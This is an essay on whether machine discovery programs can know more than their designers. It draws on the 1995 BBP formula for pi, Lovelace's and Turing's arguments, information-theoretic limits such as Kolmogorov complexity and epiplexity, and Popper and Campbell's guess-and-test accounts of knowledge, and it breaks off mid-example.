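# Can a machine that generates conjectures know more than its designers?

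## What does it mean for a machine to know more than its designers?

Machine discovery is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to find new results in science and mathematics. It began in the 1960s, when a team at Stanford wrote DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) argues that machines can now do each of the separate jobs that make up scientific work, and that the hard part is joining them together. An old doubt about the field is that people write the programs, choose the data and set the goals, so the results may have been theirs all along. King considers it still unresolved how a machine could invent concepts that its designers never specified.

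A good deal depends on what "more" means. A small case from 1995 helps, because the people involved wrote down what they knew before the search, how they ran it and how they proved the result. (They also fell out over it, which turns out to be useful too.)

### The pi formula

In 1995 a computer search turned up a new formula for π. Bailey, Borwein and Plouffe (1996), in *On the Rapid Computation of Various Polylogarithmic Constants*, gave it as

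π = Σ (1/16ⁱ) × [ 4/(8i+1) − 2/(8i+4) − 1/(8i+5) − 1/(8i+6) ]

where the sum runs over i = 0, 1, 2 and so on without end. The first term alone comes to 3.1333, and the first three add up to 3.14159. Other formulas converge faster. What makes this one special is the 16ⁱ, which lets a modest computer work out the millionth digit of π in base 16 without working out the 999,999 digits before it.

Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe began their search with a method they already understood. According to Bailey's *The BBP Algorithm for Pi* (2006), they noticed that a well-known series, log 2 = Σ 1/(k·2ᵏ), yields binary digits of log 2 from any starting position. Multiplying the series by 2ᵈ and discarding the whole-number parts skips the first d digits. Each early term then depends only on the remainder when a power of 2 is divided by k, which repeated squaring finds in very few steps, even for enormous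 powers. The method works for any constant with a series of this general shape, so they looked for more such constants.

They knew π to far more decimal places than they needed. They also had programs for finding integer relations. Given a list of numbers x₁ to xₙ, such a program searches for integers a₁ to aₙ, not all zero, that make a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ equal to zero. But they had no assurance that π had a series of the right shape.

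Judging by the recipe in *New Formulas for Pi and Related Constants*, the search needed surprisingly little. The recipe is to compute the eight sums Σ 1/(16ⁱ(8i+j)), one for each j from 1 to 8, to high precision, append π, and run the integer-relation program on the nine numbers. The program returns the formula's coefficients 4, −2, −1 and −1, with zeros for the other four sums.

A proof came afterwards, and it is short. The sum with j in the denominator equals (√2)ʲ times the integral of xʲ⁻¹/(1−x⁸) from 0 to 1/√2, as one can check by expanding 1/(1−x⁸) as a geometric series. That turns the whole right-hand side of the formula into one integral, and the substitution y = √2·x, after some cancelling, splits it into

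∫₀¹ 4y/(y²−2) dy − ∫₀¹ (4y−8)/(y²−2y+2) dy

The left integral is −2 log 2 and the right one is −2 log 2 − π, so their difference is π. Bailey and colleagues remark that this proof "entirely conceals the route to discovery", which they describe as inspired guessing combined with extensive searching. In *The Quest for Pi*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues call the derivation dishonest for the same reason.

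### Generator, selector and bias

A *conjecture* is an answer that someone or something proposes before anyone knows it to be true. In the pi search, each choice of nine whole numbers is a conjecture. The *generator* is the part of a system that produces conjectures, and the *selector* is whatever keeps some and discards the rest.

In an integer-relation program, generation and selection are closely linked. The best known, PSLQ, uses matrices of whole numbers to transform the list of numbers step by step and shrink its entries, rather than trying the possible combinations one by one. Bailey and Borwein (2020), in *PSLQ*, explain that when the program reaches a relation, the smallest entry suddenly drops to roughly the limit of the arithmetic's precision. A drop of twenty or more orders of magnitude almost always means that the relation is real. In the search for π, this drop was the first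 selector, and the proof later served as a second, stricter one.

A generator's *bias* is its tendency to produce some conjectures more often than others. The bias here was strong and came mostly from people, who allowed only powers of 16, eight particular denominators and whole-number coefficients. Even with those limits and every coefficient between −4 and 4, there are 9⁹ combinations, or about 387 million. The bias helped because a right answer happened to lie within the limits.

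The choice of base could easily have made the search fail. Most people who want digits of π want decimal ones, and Bailey and colleagues did look for a formula of the same kind in base 10. They tried every base from 2 to 128, with up to 32 denominators and very large coefficients, and found nothing except in base 16. Bailey and Borwein report that mathematicians have since proved that π has no formula of this type in any base that isn't a power of 2, so a search limited to base 10 would never have found one.

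### Three readings of "beyond what the designers possess"

The weakest reading is that nobody, including the designers, had thought of the result before the machine produced it. The pi formula meets this standard because Borwein and Plouffe had the template in mind, but nobody knew that the numbers in it would be 4, −2, −1 and −1.

A stronger reading is that the designers could not have obtained the result in practice, given their time, their skill and whatever tools they had besides the machine. The pi formula is a borderline case on this reading. Plouffe had wanted a way to reach the n-th digit of π since 1974 and still had none twenty years later. But someone who had already guessed the template could probably have evaluated the eight integrals by hand and solved for the coefficients in a week or so of dull work, so the hard part was knowing that the template was worth trying.

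Bailey and Borwein describe a relation that is much more clearly beyond what a person could find by hand. The British physicist David Broadhurst had reason to suspect that a certain constant from chaos theory was a root of a polynomial of degree 120. He ran PSLQ on a list of 121 powers of that constant, using 10,000-digit arithmetic, and got the polynomial. Its coefficients descend from 257³⁰, a 73-digit number, to 1.

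On the strongest reading, a machine knows more than its designers only if nobody could derive its result, even in principle, from what the designers put in. The pi formula fails this test because it follows from the definition of π and the rules of calculus, so a reasoner with unlimited patience could have derived it without any search. Broadhurst's polynomial also fails, as does anything else that follows from axioms the designers supplied. This makes the test very demanding for mathematics. It is more useful where a machine takes in something its designers did not supply, such as the outcome of an experiment.

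People often switch between these readings. A critic and an enthusiast can both be right about the same formula, because the critic who says that a program "only" returned what was in it is usually talking about derivability, while the enthusiast who says that it found something nobody knew is using the weakest reading.

### Four questions that get run together

A result can be missing from the published literature and still follow directly from something in it. The digit shortcut for π seems to have been new. Berkeley Lab (2000), the American national laboratory where Bailey then worked, recalled that mathematicians had not thought such a method possible. Other results from the same searches were less clearly new. Bailey and colleagues could not find one of their formulas for π² in print, but noticed that it followed from an equation in an existing book. The mathematician Donald Knuth pointed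 out further formulas of the same type that were based on entries in a published table of series.

Whether a conjecture is true is a separate matter, and so is whether anyone has proved it. Bailey and Borwein give an expression for a five-fold integral from physics that they found by computing the integral to 250 digits and running PSLQ. The match was at least 180 orders of magnitude beyond what chance would explain. They had no formal proof and marked the equation with a question mark, but said they were quite confident in it. Their confidence seems reasonable. A selector can therefore give very good grounds for believing something before anyone can say why it holds.

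Another question is whether a true result counts as knowledge if nobody understands it. The pi formula is an easy case, since any student of calculus can follow the proof. (There is still no deep reason for the particular coefficients 4, −2, −1 and −1, because a companion series adds up to zero, and adding any multiple of it gives another valid formula for π.) Broadhurst's polynomial is harder. A later computer-algebra calculation proved it, so there is excellent reason to believe it, but probably no one has ever grasped it as a whole. It counts as knowledge if knowledge means a reliable result that people can look up and use, but it may not yet count if knowledge requires a person who sees why the result is true.

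Finally, the discoverers of the pi formula disagree bitterly about who deserves the credit. According to Bailey, Plouffe ran the search with a program that Bailey had written to carry out PSLQ, an algorithm due to the mathematician and sculptor Helaman Ferguson. Plouffe (2003), in *The story behind a formula for Pi*, says that the formula came from Plouffe's own script linking two other programs, Pari-GP and Maple, that Bailey joined two months later, and that the co-authors had "found nothing at all". Plouffe wrote this account eight years after the event and with an obvious grievance, and the published papers contradict it on which program found the formula.

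Plouffe wrote in an aside that saying Bailey found the formula is like saying that the Maple and Basic program found it. He plainly meant this as an absurdity, but *New Formulas for Pi and Related Constants* uses PSLQ as the subject of the verb "discovers", so ordinary usage doesn't settle who or what found the formula. The formula is equally new and true whoever gets the credit, and showing that the credit belongs to people doesn't show that people already knew the result.

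### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The English mathematician Ada Lovelace gave the classic statement of the doubt in 1843, in her notes on Charles Babbage's design for the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that would take its instructions from punched cards. She wrote in the notes, which Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces, that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, and its job was to help make available "what we are already acquainted with".

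Lovelace was less sceptical than those lines alone suggest. One note earlier, she had written that people might invent arbitrary laws and set the engine to work on them, and so get numerical results they would not otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she expected little practical use from this. The engine might also produce results that science would one day need but that people could not in practice calculate accurately. Her example was the Moon's orbit. Astronomers had published about 295 coefficients for its irregularities, and their calculations disagreed even on the sign of fourteen of them. But she denied that the engine had any power of "anticipating any analytical relations or truths", meaning that it could not get ahead of the analysis people gave it.

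The mathematician Alan Turing considered the objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the best version of it was that a machine can never take us by surprise, and he answered, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He thought that people who believe otherwise falsely assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. He also anticipated the reply that such surprises come from a creative act in the human observer and reflect no credit on the machine. He answered that finding something surprising takes just as much of a creative act when the source is a person or a book.

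This doesn't obviously answer Lovelace's point. The University of Birmingham essay *What got lost in translation* finds it peculiar that Turing turned a claim about originating into one about surprise. The complaint seems fair, because surprise depends on what the observer failed to foresee, and Turing admitted that many of his surprises came from hurried, slipshod calculation. At most, such surprises establish the weakest of the three readings.

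Turing raised a stronger objection in passing when he asked who can be certain that their own original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the effect of following well-known general principles. If having teachers doesn't disqualify a person from originating something, then having programmers cannot by itself disqualify a machine.

### The Meno paradox and the two-step challenge

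This question raises a much older puzzle that applies to people as well as machines. In Plato's *Meno* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1924), Meno asks Socrates how he will look for something when he doesn't know at all what it is, and how he will recognise it if he finds it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma: nobody can inquire into what they know, since they already have it, or into what they don't know, since they cannot tell what to inquire about. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi later raised the same puzzle about scientific problems and concluded that scientists must rely on knowledge they cannot put into words. Bradie replied in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* that the puzzle can be resolved without appealing to such knowledge.

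Meno's two questions concern different parts of a search. His question about how to recognise the answer concerns the selector, and the pi search provides a fairly satisfactory answer. The program needed only a test that a right formula would pass and a wrong one would almost certainly fail, not a copy of the formula to compare its output with. His question about where to look concerns the generator, and the pi search is a less satisfactory answer to it because people told the program where to look.

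A two-step challenge starts from this point. The first step is the claim that a designed generator contains only what its designers put into it. The American computer scientist Arthur Samuel said as much in *Science* in 1960, writing that, apart from the odd malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). On this view, the template, the algorithm and the digits of π had already determined what the pi search returned.

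The second step answers the objection that guessing and testing can yield things nobody put in, by pointing out that the quality of the guesses also needs explaining. A clever algorithm can handle a few hundred million combinations. But without the template, if any formula of 40 symbols from an alphabet of 20 is allowed, there are about 10⁵² strings, nearly all of them nonsense. A generator with no helpful bias would never get anywhere, so one that succeeds must have a bias that makes its guesses far better than chance, and that bias needs a source. If the designers supplied it, the first step applies again. If some earlier process supplied it, that process must have had a good bias of its own, which also needs explaining, unless the chain goes back, as the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed, to guesses made with no foresight.

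## Is everything a program outputs already contained in what was put into it?

Samuel's remark that a computer returns only what people have put into it is the conclusion of an argument that people rarely write out in full. It goes like this:

1. A program and its input together fix the output.
2. The designers supplied both the program and the input.
3. So the things the designers supplied fix the output.
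4. So the output contains nothing that the designers did not already have.

Line 1 is true of ordinary programs, if we count any random numbers they use as part of the input. Line 2 holds for the pi search, where people supplied the template, the relation-finding algorithm and the digits of pi. It is less certain for a machine connected to a laboratory, but if we assume it for now, line 3 follows. Line 4 does not follow, because determining a result is not the same as knowing it.

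A person can write something down without knowing everything it determines. Anyone who writes down the 21-digit number 2⁶⁷ − 1 has fixed its prime factors. In 1876 the French mathematician Édouard Lucas showed that the number was not prime, but his method did not give its factors. Nobody knew them until 1903, when the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that they were 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287.

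A defender of the argument can keep line 4 by using the strongest reading of "more", so that "already have" means "could in principle derive". But on that reading Cole found nothing new either, and neither has anyone else who proved a theorem from known axioms. That consequence seems too implausible to accept just to defend a claim about machines.

### The scandal of deduction

In his reply to Lovelace, Turing pointed out that it is a fallacy to treat everything that follows from a fact as already known. He added that people who commit this fallacy come to see no merit in merely working out consequences.

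Philosophers' accounts of information have lent the fallacy respectable support. In the 1950s Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap measured the information in a statement by the possibilities it rules out. The conclusion of a valid argument rules out nothing that the premises, taken together, don't already rule out, so on this measure valid reasoning never informs anyone of anything. The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction", echoing an older complaint that the unsolved problem of induction was a scandal of philosophy.

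The printed clues in a Sudoku puzzle rule out every completed grid but one. By Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measure, a person who has read the clues therefore already has all the information in the solution, even though they still have to work it out.

Hintikka responded by distinguishing two kinds of information. Depth information counts only the possibilities that would survive unlimited reasoning. Deduction never increases it, and in general no program can compute it. Surface information counts the possibilities that still look open after a limited amount of reasoning, and deduction increases it by showing that some of these possibilities are contradictory. In his account, the informative steps are those that introduce new objects, as when a geometer draws an extra line in a diagram.

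This works well for geometry but less well for Sudoku. Solving a Sudoku requires no new individuals, only checking many yes-or-no possibilities, yet the solver still learns something. The amount of work needed to get from the clues to the answer seems to be what matters there.

### What the mathematics of information rules out

Someone might still hope to prove line 4 from information theory, which has several results that sound much like it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the main ones.

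The *data-processing inequality* concerns three random quantities. W is some fact about the world, X is the data that someone has collected about it, and Y is whatever a computer makes out of X. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I(X; W), the *mutual information*, is the number of bits by which learning X reduces uncertainty about W. If W is whether a patient has a tumour, X is a scan and Y is a processed image, then no processing can make the image more informative about the tumour than the scan was.

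The inequality limits what a machine can learn about the world from a fixed set of data. Processing a blurred scan can still help a doctor, because mutual information measures what an ideal reader could extract from the scan, and doctors are not ideal readers. The inequality also barely applies to mathematics, because information in this sense requires that W could have turned out differently. Since the coefficients in the pi formula could not have, the uncertainty about them is zero from the start and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0.

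A second result does apply to fixed objects such as the digits of π. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. (The choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant.) If f is a program that turns x into f(x), then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + O(1)

where K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and O(1) stands for a constant that does not depend on x. The reason is simple: to print f(x), one can join the shortest program for x to the shortest description of f and add a few bits of glue.

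No program can print a string whose Kolmogorov complexity is much greater than that of the program and its input together. But this measure ignores running time. The first trillion digits of π have very low complexity, because a short program can print them and specifying where to stop takes only about 40 bits. Anyone who wants the last of those digits still has to compute it.

K doesn't measure knowledge either. The easiest way to produce a string of high complexity is to flip a coin a million times, but nobody would call the result a discovery. Conversely, output of low complexity can include many discoveries. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* (kothasuhas, 2025) gives the example of all the theorems that pass the checks of Lean, a language in which computers verify proofs. A short program can list them all by generating every possible string and running the checker on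 each. That program "contains" all the mathematics that anyone will ever verify in Lean, in roughly the sense that an alphabet contains every book.

The third result, proved by Gregory Chaitin in 1974, is that a consistent formal system with N bits of axioms cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity much above N. Suppose the system proves, for some string x, that K(x) > L. Then a program can go through all the system's proofs in order, stop at the first one that establishes K(x) > L for some string, and print that string. This program needs the axioms (N bits), the number L (about log₂ L bits) and a fixed search routine (c bits). If L is larger than N + log₂ L + c, then a program shorter than L bits has printed a string that was proved to have no program that short, which is a contradiction.

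Chaitin's theorem rules out proofs of one kind of statement, namely that a given string is highly complex. It does not limit how deep, surprising or useful other theorems may be. People sometimes take it to mean that a theory cannot prove anything more complex than its axioms, which is false if taken literally. Let x be a number made of a million random digits. The theorem "x = x" is enormously complex in Kolmogorov's sense, because any program that prints it has to include x, yet it follows immediately from even very weak axioms. The limit Chaitin's theorem does set applies equally to a human mathematician and a machine working from the same axioms.

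Finzi and colleagues trace the whole difficulty to the assumption, shared by all these results, that the observer has unlimited time to compute. For such an observer, having the information that determines an output is the same as knowing the output.

### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Their remedy is to put a time limit into the definition. Let X be a random string of n bits, which in practice stands for a whole dataset. Let T be a budget, meaning the number of steps an observer can afford. The observer may use any program P that can do two jobs within the budget: draw samples that resemble the data, and state the probability P(x) that it assigns to any string x. Each such program has a cost in bits,

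|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program and E means the average over X. The second term is the number of bits one needs to record the actual data with the program's help. A program that gives the data high probability makes that record short, but it may have to be long itself.

Let P\* be the program that gives the smallest total description length. The *epiplexity* of X, written S_T(X), is the length of P\*. The *time-bounded entropy*, H_T(X), is the other term in that total, E[log₂ 1/P\*(X)]. Epiplexity measures the amount of structure worth learning for this observer, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks like noise afterwards.

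A million fair coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every string equal probability, and longer programs don't predict the flips any better. The flips' time-bounded entropy is about a million bits. A string that alternates 0 and 1 scores low on both measures. English text has a good deal of each.

Computation can raise time-bounded entropy, and Finzi and colleagues prove it using pseudorandom generators. Such a generator, G, stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can reliably tell from noise. With a seed of k bits, an output of n bits and any budget that grows as a polynomial in the length, the theorem is

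H(G(U_k)) − H(U_k) > n − k − nε(k) − c

Here U_k is a seed drawn with all values equally likely, ε(k) is the small margin by which an efficient test can tell the output from noise, and c is a constant. If a thousand-bit seed yields a million bits and the corrections are small, the time-bounded entropy rises by about 999,000 bits. The ordinary entropy stays at a thousand. (The theorem assumes that such generators exist. Cryptography relies on them, but nobody has proved it.)

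This shows that a deterministic program can create something new for a limited observer, though here the new material looks like noise. Finzi and colleagues also prove that the output of such a generator has almost no epiplexity, so this theorem alone doesn't show that machines can produce knowledge. Their result about structure is much weaker. Under similar cryptographic assumptions, they prove that there are datasets whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. This guaranteed growth is modest, and the proof doesn't provide an example of such a dataset. They think it likely that no general limit ties the epiplexity of an output to the length of the program that generated it, but they base this on experiments and have not proved it.

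### Three one-line programs

Nobody can search through every possible program, so the experiments use neural networks. A network's *loss* is the average number of bits it needs to encode the next piece of data, and it usually falls during training. The area between the loss curve and its final level is a rough estimate of epiplexity. This area is small for noise, because the loss never falls, and for trivial data, because the loss falls at once. It is large when the loss declines slowly over a long time. A more rigorous method trains a "student" network on data from a "teacher" and adds up the bits needed to steer the student at each step.

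The first experiment uses elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that are on or off, and at every step each cell takes a new value that depends only on itself and its two neighbours. There are eight possible neighbourhoods and so 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues picked three, and each fits in a sentence:

- Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value.
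- Rule 30 takes the left neighbour's value and flips it if the cell itself or its right neighbour is on.
- Rule 54 takes the cell's own value and flips it if either neighbour is on.

For each rule, the researchers started from random rows of 64 cells and ran the rule for 1,000 steps to get past its early behaviour. They then trained language-model-style networks, in six widths and five depths, to predict the row 48 steps later, and calculated the costs for a test set of 100 million tokens.

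Each step of Rule 15 shifts the row and flips every cell, so after 48 steps the flips cancel out and the row has only shifted. The networks learned this quickly, and both time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were low. The networks made no progress on Rule 30, so time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was negligible. On Rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as the networks got more computing power. Entropy was moderate and epiplexity was high.

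The older measures cannot distinguish these cases. Each rule takes eight bits to specify, and in all three the starting row fully determines the later row. Rules 30 and 54 are nearly the same program, differing only in two swapped bits. Yet Rule 30 generates something close to noise while Rule 54 generates patterns worth learning, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell this by inspecting the rule and the starting row.

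### The Game of Life

The Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Conway devised, is the clearest example of the sort of structure a one-line rule can produce. It runs on a square grid where each cell has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and every other cell is dead at the next step.

Four live cells in a square never change, because each has three live neighbours and no dead cell beside them has more than two. Three live cells in a horizontal line do change. The two end cells have one live neighbour each and die, while the dead cells above and below the middle one have three and come alive. The line becomes vertical, and a step later it is horizontal again. A five-cell pattern called the glider regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

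Suppose someone wants to know where a lone glider in the Game of Life will be after 4,000 steps on a board of 2,000 by 2,000 cells. A program that applies the rule to every cell at every step makes 16 billion updates. A program that can detect a glider divides 4,000 by four and moves it 1,000 cells along the diagonal. The second program is far quicker but longer, because it has to include facts about gliders. On a crowded board it would need a catalogue of objects, with their speeds and what happens when they collide. An observer who cannot compute the 16 billion updates has to learn this catalogue, so the game has higher epiplexity for an observer with less computing power.

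Conway did not put the catalogue into the game's rule. In 1970 he conjectured that no pattern in the game could grow forever, and offered $50 to anyone who could prove or disprove it. A group at MIT led by the programmer Bill Gosper won the money the same year with a pattern that keeps producing gliders forever, which showed that Conway had guessed wrong about what his own two-sentence rule implied.

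Finzi and colleagues use this picture to define emergence. They call a system emergent if a rich and a poor observer see about the same amount of structure in a single step, but the gap between what they see over many steps grows without limit as the system gets larger. They have not proved that the Game of Life meets this definition, and they expect this to be difficult because small changes to the rule can destroy the interesting behaviour.

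They tested the idea on Rule 54 instead. Some networks had to predict the row 64 steps ahead directly, while others could write out intermediate rows first, in 2, 4, 8 or 16 stages. With modest amounts of computing, the direct networks gave the shortest description, and their epiplexity rose as the budget grew, which fits the idea that they were learning more about the moving patterns. Past a certain budget, the 16-stage networks suddenly became the better choice, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. The likely reason is that these networks had learned the rule itself and had enough computing to run it, so they didn't need a catalogue of the patterns, which is useful only to an observer who can't run the rule.

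### Having to work backwards

A learner can also end up with more than the generating program contains by running that program in reverse. Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. The author of a murder mystery can choose the murderer first and invent the clues afterwards. A model that predicts the murderer's name has to infer it from the clues, which the author never had to do.

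Researchers built a simple version with Rule 30, run for four steps on a row of 32 cells. They hid between zero and five of the starting cells and trained networks to predict the result. With h cells hidden, the loss settled at h bits, the lowest possible. The computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, as would be expected if the network were trying all 2ʰ ways to fill in the hidden cells and discarding those that conflicted with the part of the answer already visible. The program that generated the data does no such search, and the measured epiplexity rose as more cells were hidden.

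An easier test used random sequences of eight symbols, each sequence with its own table of how likely every symbol is to follow every other. The program that generated the sequences used only the table. The networks could look up the probabilities in the visible part of the table, but had to estimate any hidden ones from the sequence so far. Their losses matched those of a learner that does both. Epiplexity was highest when only part of the table was hidden, since a network then needs both skills.

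### How much epiplexity shows

A model may learn a lot of structure from its data that is useless for a given task, and Finzi and colleagues are explicit that epiplexity measures only how much the model learns. They do have some encouraging evidence from models trained on chess games, which were written either with the moves first and the final board last, or the other way round. Putting the board first forces a model to work out how the position could have arisen, and it gave higher epiplexity. After further training, the board-first models were clearly better at judging who was winning, but only equally good at chess puzzles.

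*A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) shows that a dataset with more total structure can have less useful structure. Li made two artificial datasets of 64-token sequences, in which a long patterned opening precedes six tokens that carry a label. The first dataset had elaborate openings and a label that was informative in about 10% of cases, while the second had simple openings and a label that was informative in 95%. The first dataset scored higher on a measure meant to reflect total learned structure in all three training runs. But when Li altered the openings and tested how well a small network could read the label, the second dataset gave the better result in two of the three runs.

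Li's score is essentially the lowest loss a model reaches. Finzi and colleagues distinguish that sharply from epiplexity, so this does not directly test their measure. The general construction still seems right, and it supports the limit they state.

The estimates also deserve some caution, and for now it is safer to trust the ranking of datasets than the number of bits estimated for each. On the original datasets, the loss-curve method usually gave figures several times larger than the teacher-student method did. *Requential Coding* (2026), a fuller treatment of the teacher-student method, reports model descriptions that are orders of magnitude shorter. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives the loss-curve method some theoretical support by proving that the quantity it measures is an upper bound on one kind of description length for a trained network.

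Another objection is that the designers have the program's code, unlike a learner who sees only its output. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies epiplexity to markets, notes that the epiplexity of a simulator's output can collapse if the learner is given the simulator's code. The output may therefore contain nothing new for the designers.

In the Rule 54 experiment, the code is eight bits long, so receiving it saves a learner almost nothing in description length. The epiplexity collapsed because the learner had enough compute to run the code. This suggests that designers who have a program but cannot carry out its steps themselves are like a learner with too little compute, and they overcome that limit by running the machine. The experiment supports the claim that machines can produce results their designers could not have reached in practice, but it does not support the strongest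 reading.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) are doubtful about self-improving AI, and in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* they treat the classical theorems as a fixed limit on information. But they accept that under finite resources, different representations and search procedures make different parts of the same information accessible.

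### Machines that are not closed

So far we have assumed line 2 of the argument, that the designers supplied both the program and the input. Line 2 is false for a machine that runs tests on the world, because the designers did not supply the instrument's reading, even if they built the instrument and chose the experiment.

The data-processing inequality still holds in such a case, but the limit on the output's information about W becomes I(X, Z; W), the information in the designers' data X and the reading Z together. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 compounds blocks an enzyme, and that nothing in the designers' data favours any of them. Then I(X; W) is zero, and a machine that only reasons about those data can do no better than a random guess, however long it runs. If the machine can test half of the remaining compounds in a single batch, each test yields one bit, and ten tests identify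 the compound.

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that train on data they generate themselves. Without an outside signal, such a model cannot gain information about the original source and tends to degrade. It can keep improving only while an outside signal carries relevant information that it does not yet have.

Openness in this sense does not depend on whether people are involved. Zenil and colleagues point out that a system could read instruments, run experiments and correct itself with hardly any human labour and still be open. A laboratory whose many staff consulted only their own model's output would be closed.

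A proof checker can correct a machine, as observation and experiment can, but unlike them it adds no information from outside. People wrote the checker, and its verdict follows from the axioms and the proof, so whatever a machine gains by using one, it gains by computing. That may be enough in mathematics, since the axioms already settle whatever can be proved from them, but computing alone can't establish which compound blocks an enzyme.

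## How can guessing and testing produce knowledge that nobody supplied?

A chemist looking for a compound that blocks an enzyme needs only a supply of candidates and an experiment in which the right one behaves differently from the rest. The philosopher Karl Popper and the psychologist Donald Campbell thought that all new knowledge of the world comes from some version of this procedure. Critics dispute that all of it does, but the procedure can produce knowledge that its designer didn't supply.

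### Conjecture and refutation

Popper argued that scientists guess their theories rather than extract them from observations. On his account, they guess a theory, deduce a prediction from it that an observation could contradict, and then make the observation. If the observation contradicts the prediction, they drop the theory and guess again.

Suppose a sealed box prints the numbers 1, 2 and 4. One guess is that each number is double the last, which predicts 8 next. Another is that the gaps grow by one each time, which predicts 7. The box prints 7. This refutes the doubling rule by ordinary deduction, because the rule implied 8. But it doesn't prove the gap rule, because "add the last two numbers, plus one" also gives 1, 2, 4, 7. These two rules first disagree on the next number, which is 11 under the gap rule and 12 under the other.

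The British philosopher David Miller defends a strict version of this view in *Machine Guessing*. He argues that no recognisable procedure generates conjectures, that refutations are deductive, and that the only job of logic in discovery is to help eliminate bad guesses. One of his reasons, which the box illustrates, is that people can generalise from the same experience in any number of ways, so the experience cannot dictate the theory. He makes no exception for a program with a built-in rule for producing hypotheses, because somebody has guessed that the rule suits the task.

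Miller also holds that a conjecture that survives its tests is no more justified than it was before, and that knowledge doesn't need justification. Many philosophers would not go that far. But on either view, someone who had two possible rules for the box and has now ruled one out has learned something, and they learned it from the 7 that came from the box.

### Campbell's three conditions

In 1960 Campbell set out a more general version. His last paper, published posthumously in Evolution and Cognition (1997), reprints the main passages. The procedure needs a mechanism that introduces variation, a consistent process of selection, and a mechanism that preserves or reproduces the selected variations. These steps can be repeated without a theory or even a mind.

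One of Campbell's examples was the paramecium, a single-celled organism. When a paramecium swims into an obstacle, it backs up, turns and sets off in another direction, repeating this until it finds a clear path. The turns are the variation and the obstacle is the selector. The paramecium retains very little, because it continues along the clear path but doesn't remember it at the next obstacle. Cziko (1995), in *The Development and Functioning of Thought*, describes the bacterium *E. coli* in similar terms. When it is getting no closer to food, it tumbles and heads off in a random direction, which is as likely to be the one it just abandoned as any other. Both organisms solve their problem without accumulating knowledge.

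According to the theory of the immunologists Niels Jerne and Macfarlane Burnet, the immune system makes a huge variety of antibodies without receiving any description of the invading toxin. A few happen to bind to the toxin, and the body then mass-produces those few.

*Variations in Variation and Selection* (Bickhard and Campbell, 2003) extends the idea to crystals. Molecules in a solution drift and turn independently of the crystal growing there, and the ones that arrive in the right place at the right angle stick. If the solution is too hot, nothing stays attached, and at absolute zero nothing moves, so no new arrangement can form. Campbell thought that in general, as in crystals, the mechanisms that preserve old results work against those that produce new ones, so both have to be compromised.

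It would be odd to say that a salt crystal knows anything. Campbell once counted any well-adapted feature of an organism as knowledge, but in 1995 he reserved the term for processes such as perception and learning, which spare an organism from having to risk its life to test everything.

The same procedure has a long history in computing. The artificial intelligence pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon called it "generate and test". *The trial-and-error method* (Heylighen and Turchin, 1996) treats Newell and Simon's version, Popper's and Campbell's as one method under three names.

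### Having a test without having an answer

A person can write a test without knowing what will pass it. For example, long before Cole factored 2⁶⁷ − 1, anyone could have written a perfect test for a pair of factors. The test is to multiply two whole numbers greater than 1 and check whether the product is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927.

Checking a candidate can also take far less work than finding one. In the 1870s the English economist W. Stanley Jevons asked his readers which two numbers multiply to give 8,616,460,799. He thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know. The answer is 89,681 and 96,079. Multiplying them to check takes a few minutes with a pencil, but finding them by trying one prime after another takes more than 8,000 divisions. Jevons knew the answer, but the multiplication would have confirmed it even if he had forgotten it.

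The French philosopher Paul Souriau argued in 1881 that an inventor has to start at random, because he knows what conditions the idea must meet but not which train of thought will lead to it. Cziko quotes the passage.

A geometry puzzle from the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler shows what guessing and testing is like for the person doing it. A rectangle has one corner at the centre of a circle and the opposite corner on the circumference, and the task is to find the length of the diagonal that joins the other two corners. The answer is obvious once someone draws the second diagonal, which runs from the centre to the circumference. That line is a radius, and the diagonals of a rectangle are equal, so the first diagonal is as long as the radius. Köhler asked why anyone would think of drawing the second diagonal before knowing what it would show.

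Cziko suggests that the brain produces one rearrangement of the figure after another until it recognises one that works. Many people who have been stuck on such a puzzle will find this plausible, but that is not strong evidence. Cziko notes that Campbell did no psychological experiments on the theory and admitted that it was very hard to test.

### A hidden string of 20 bits

The value of a test depends heavily on how much each answer reveals. Suppose someone has to find a hidden string of 20 zeros and ones, and all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible strings are equally likely. If the test shows only whether the whole string is right, going through the strings in counting order takes about 524,000 guesses on average.

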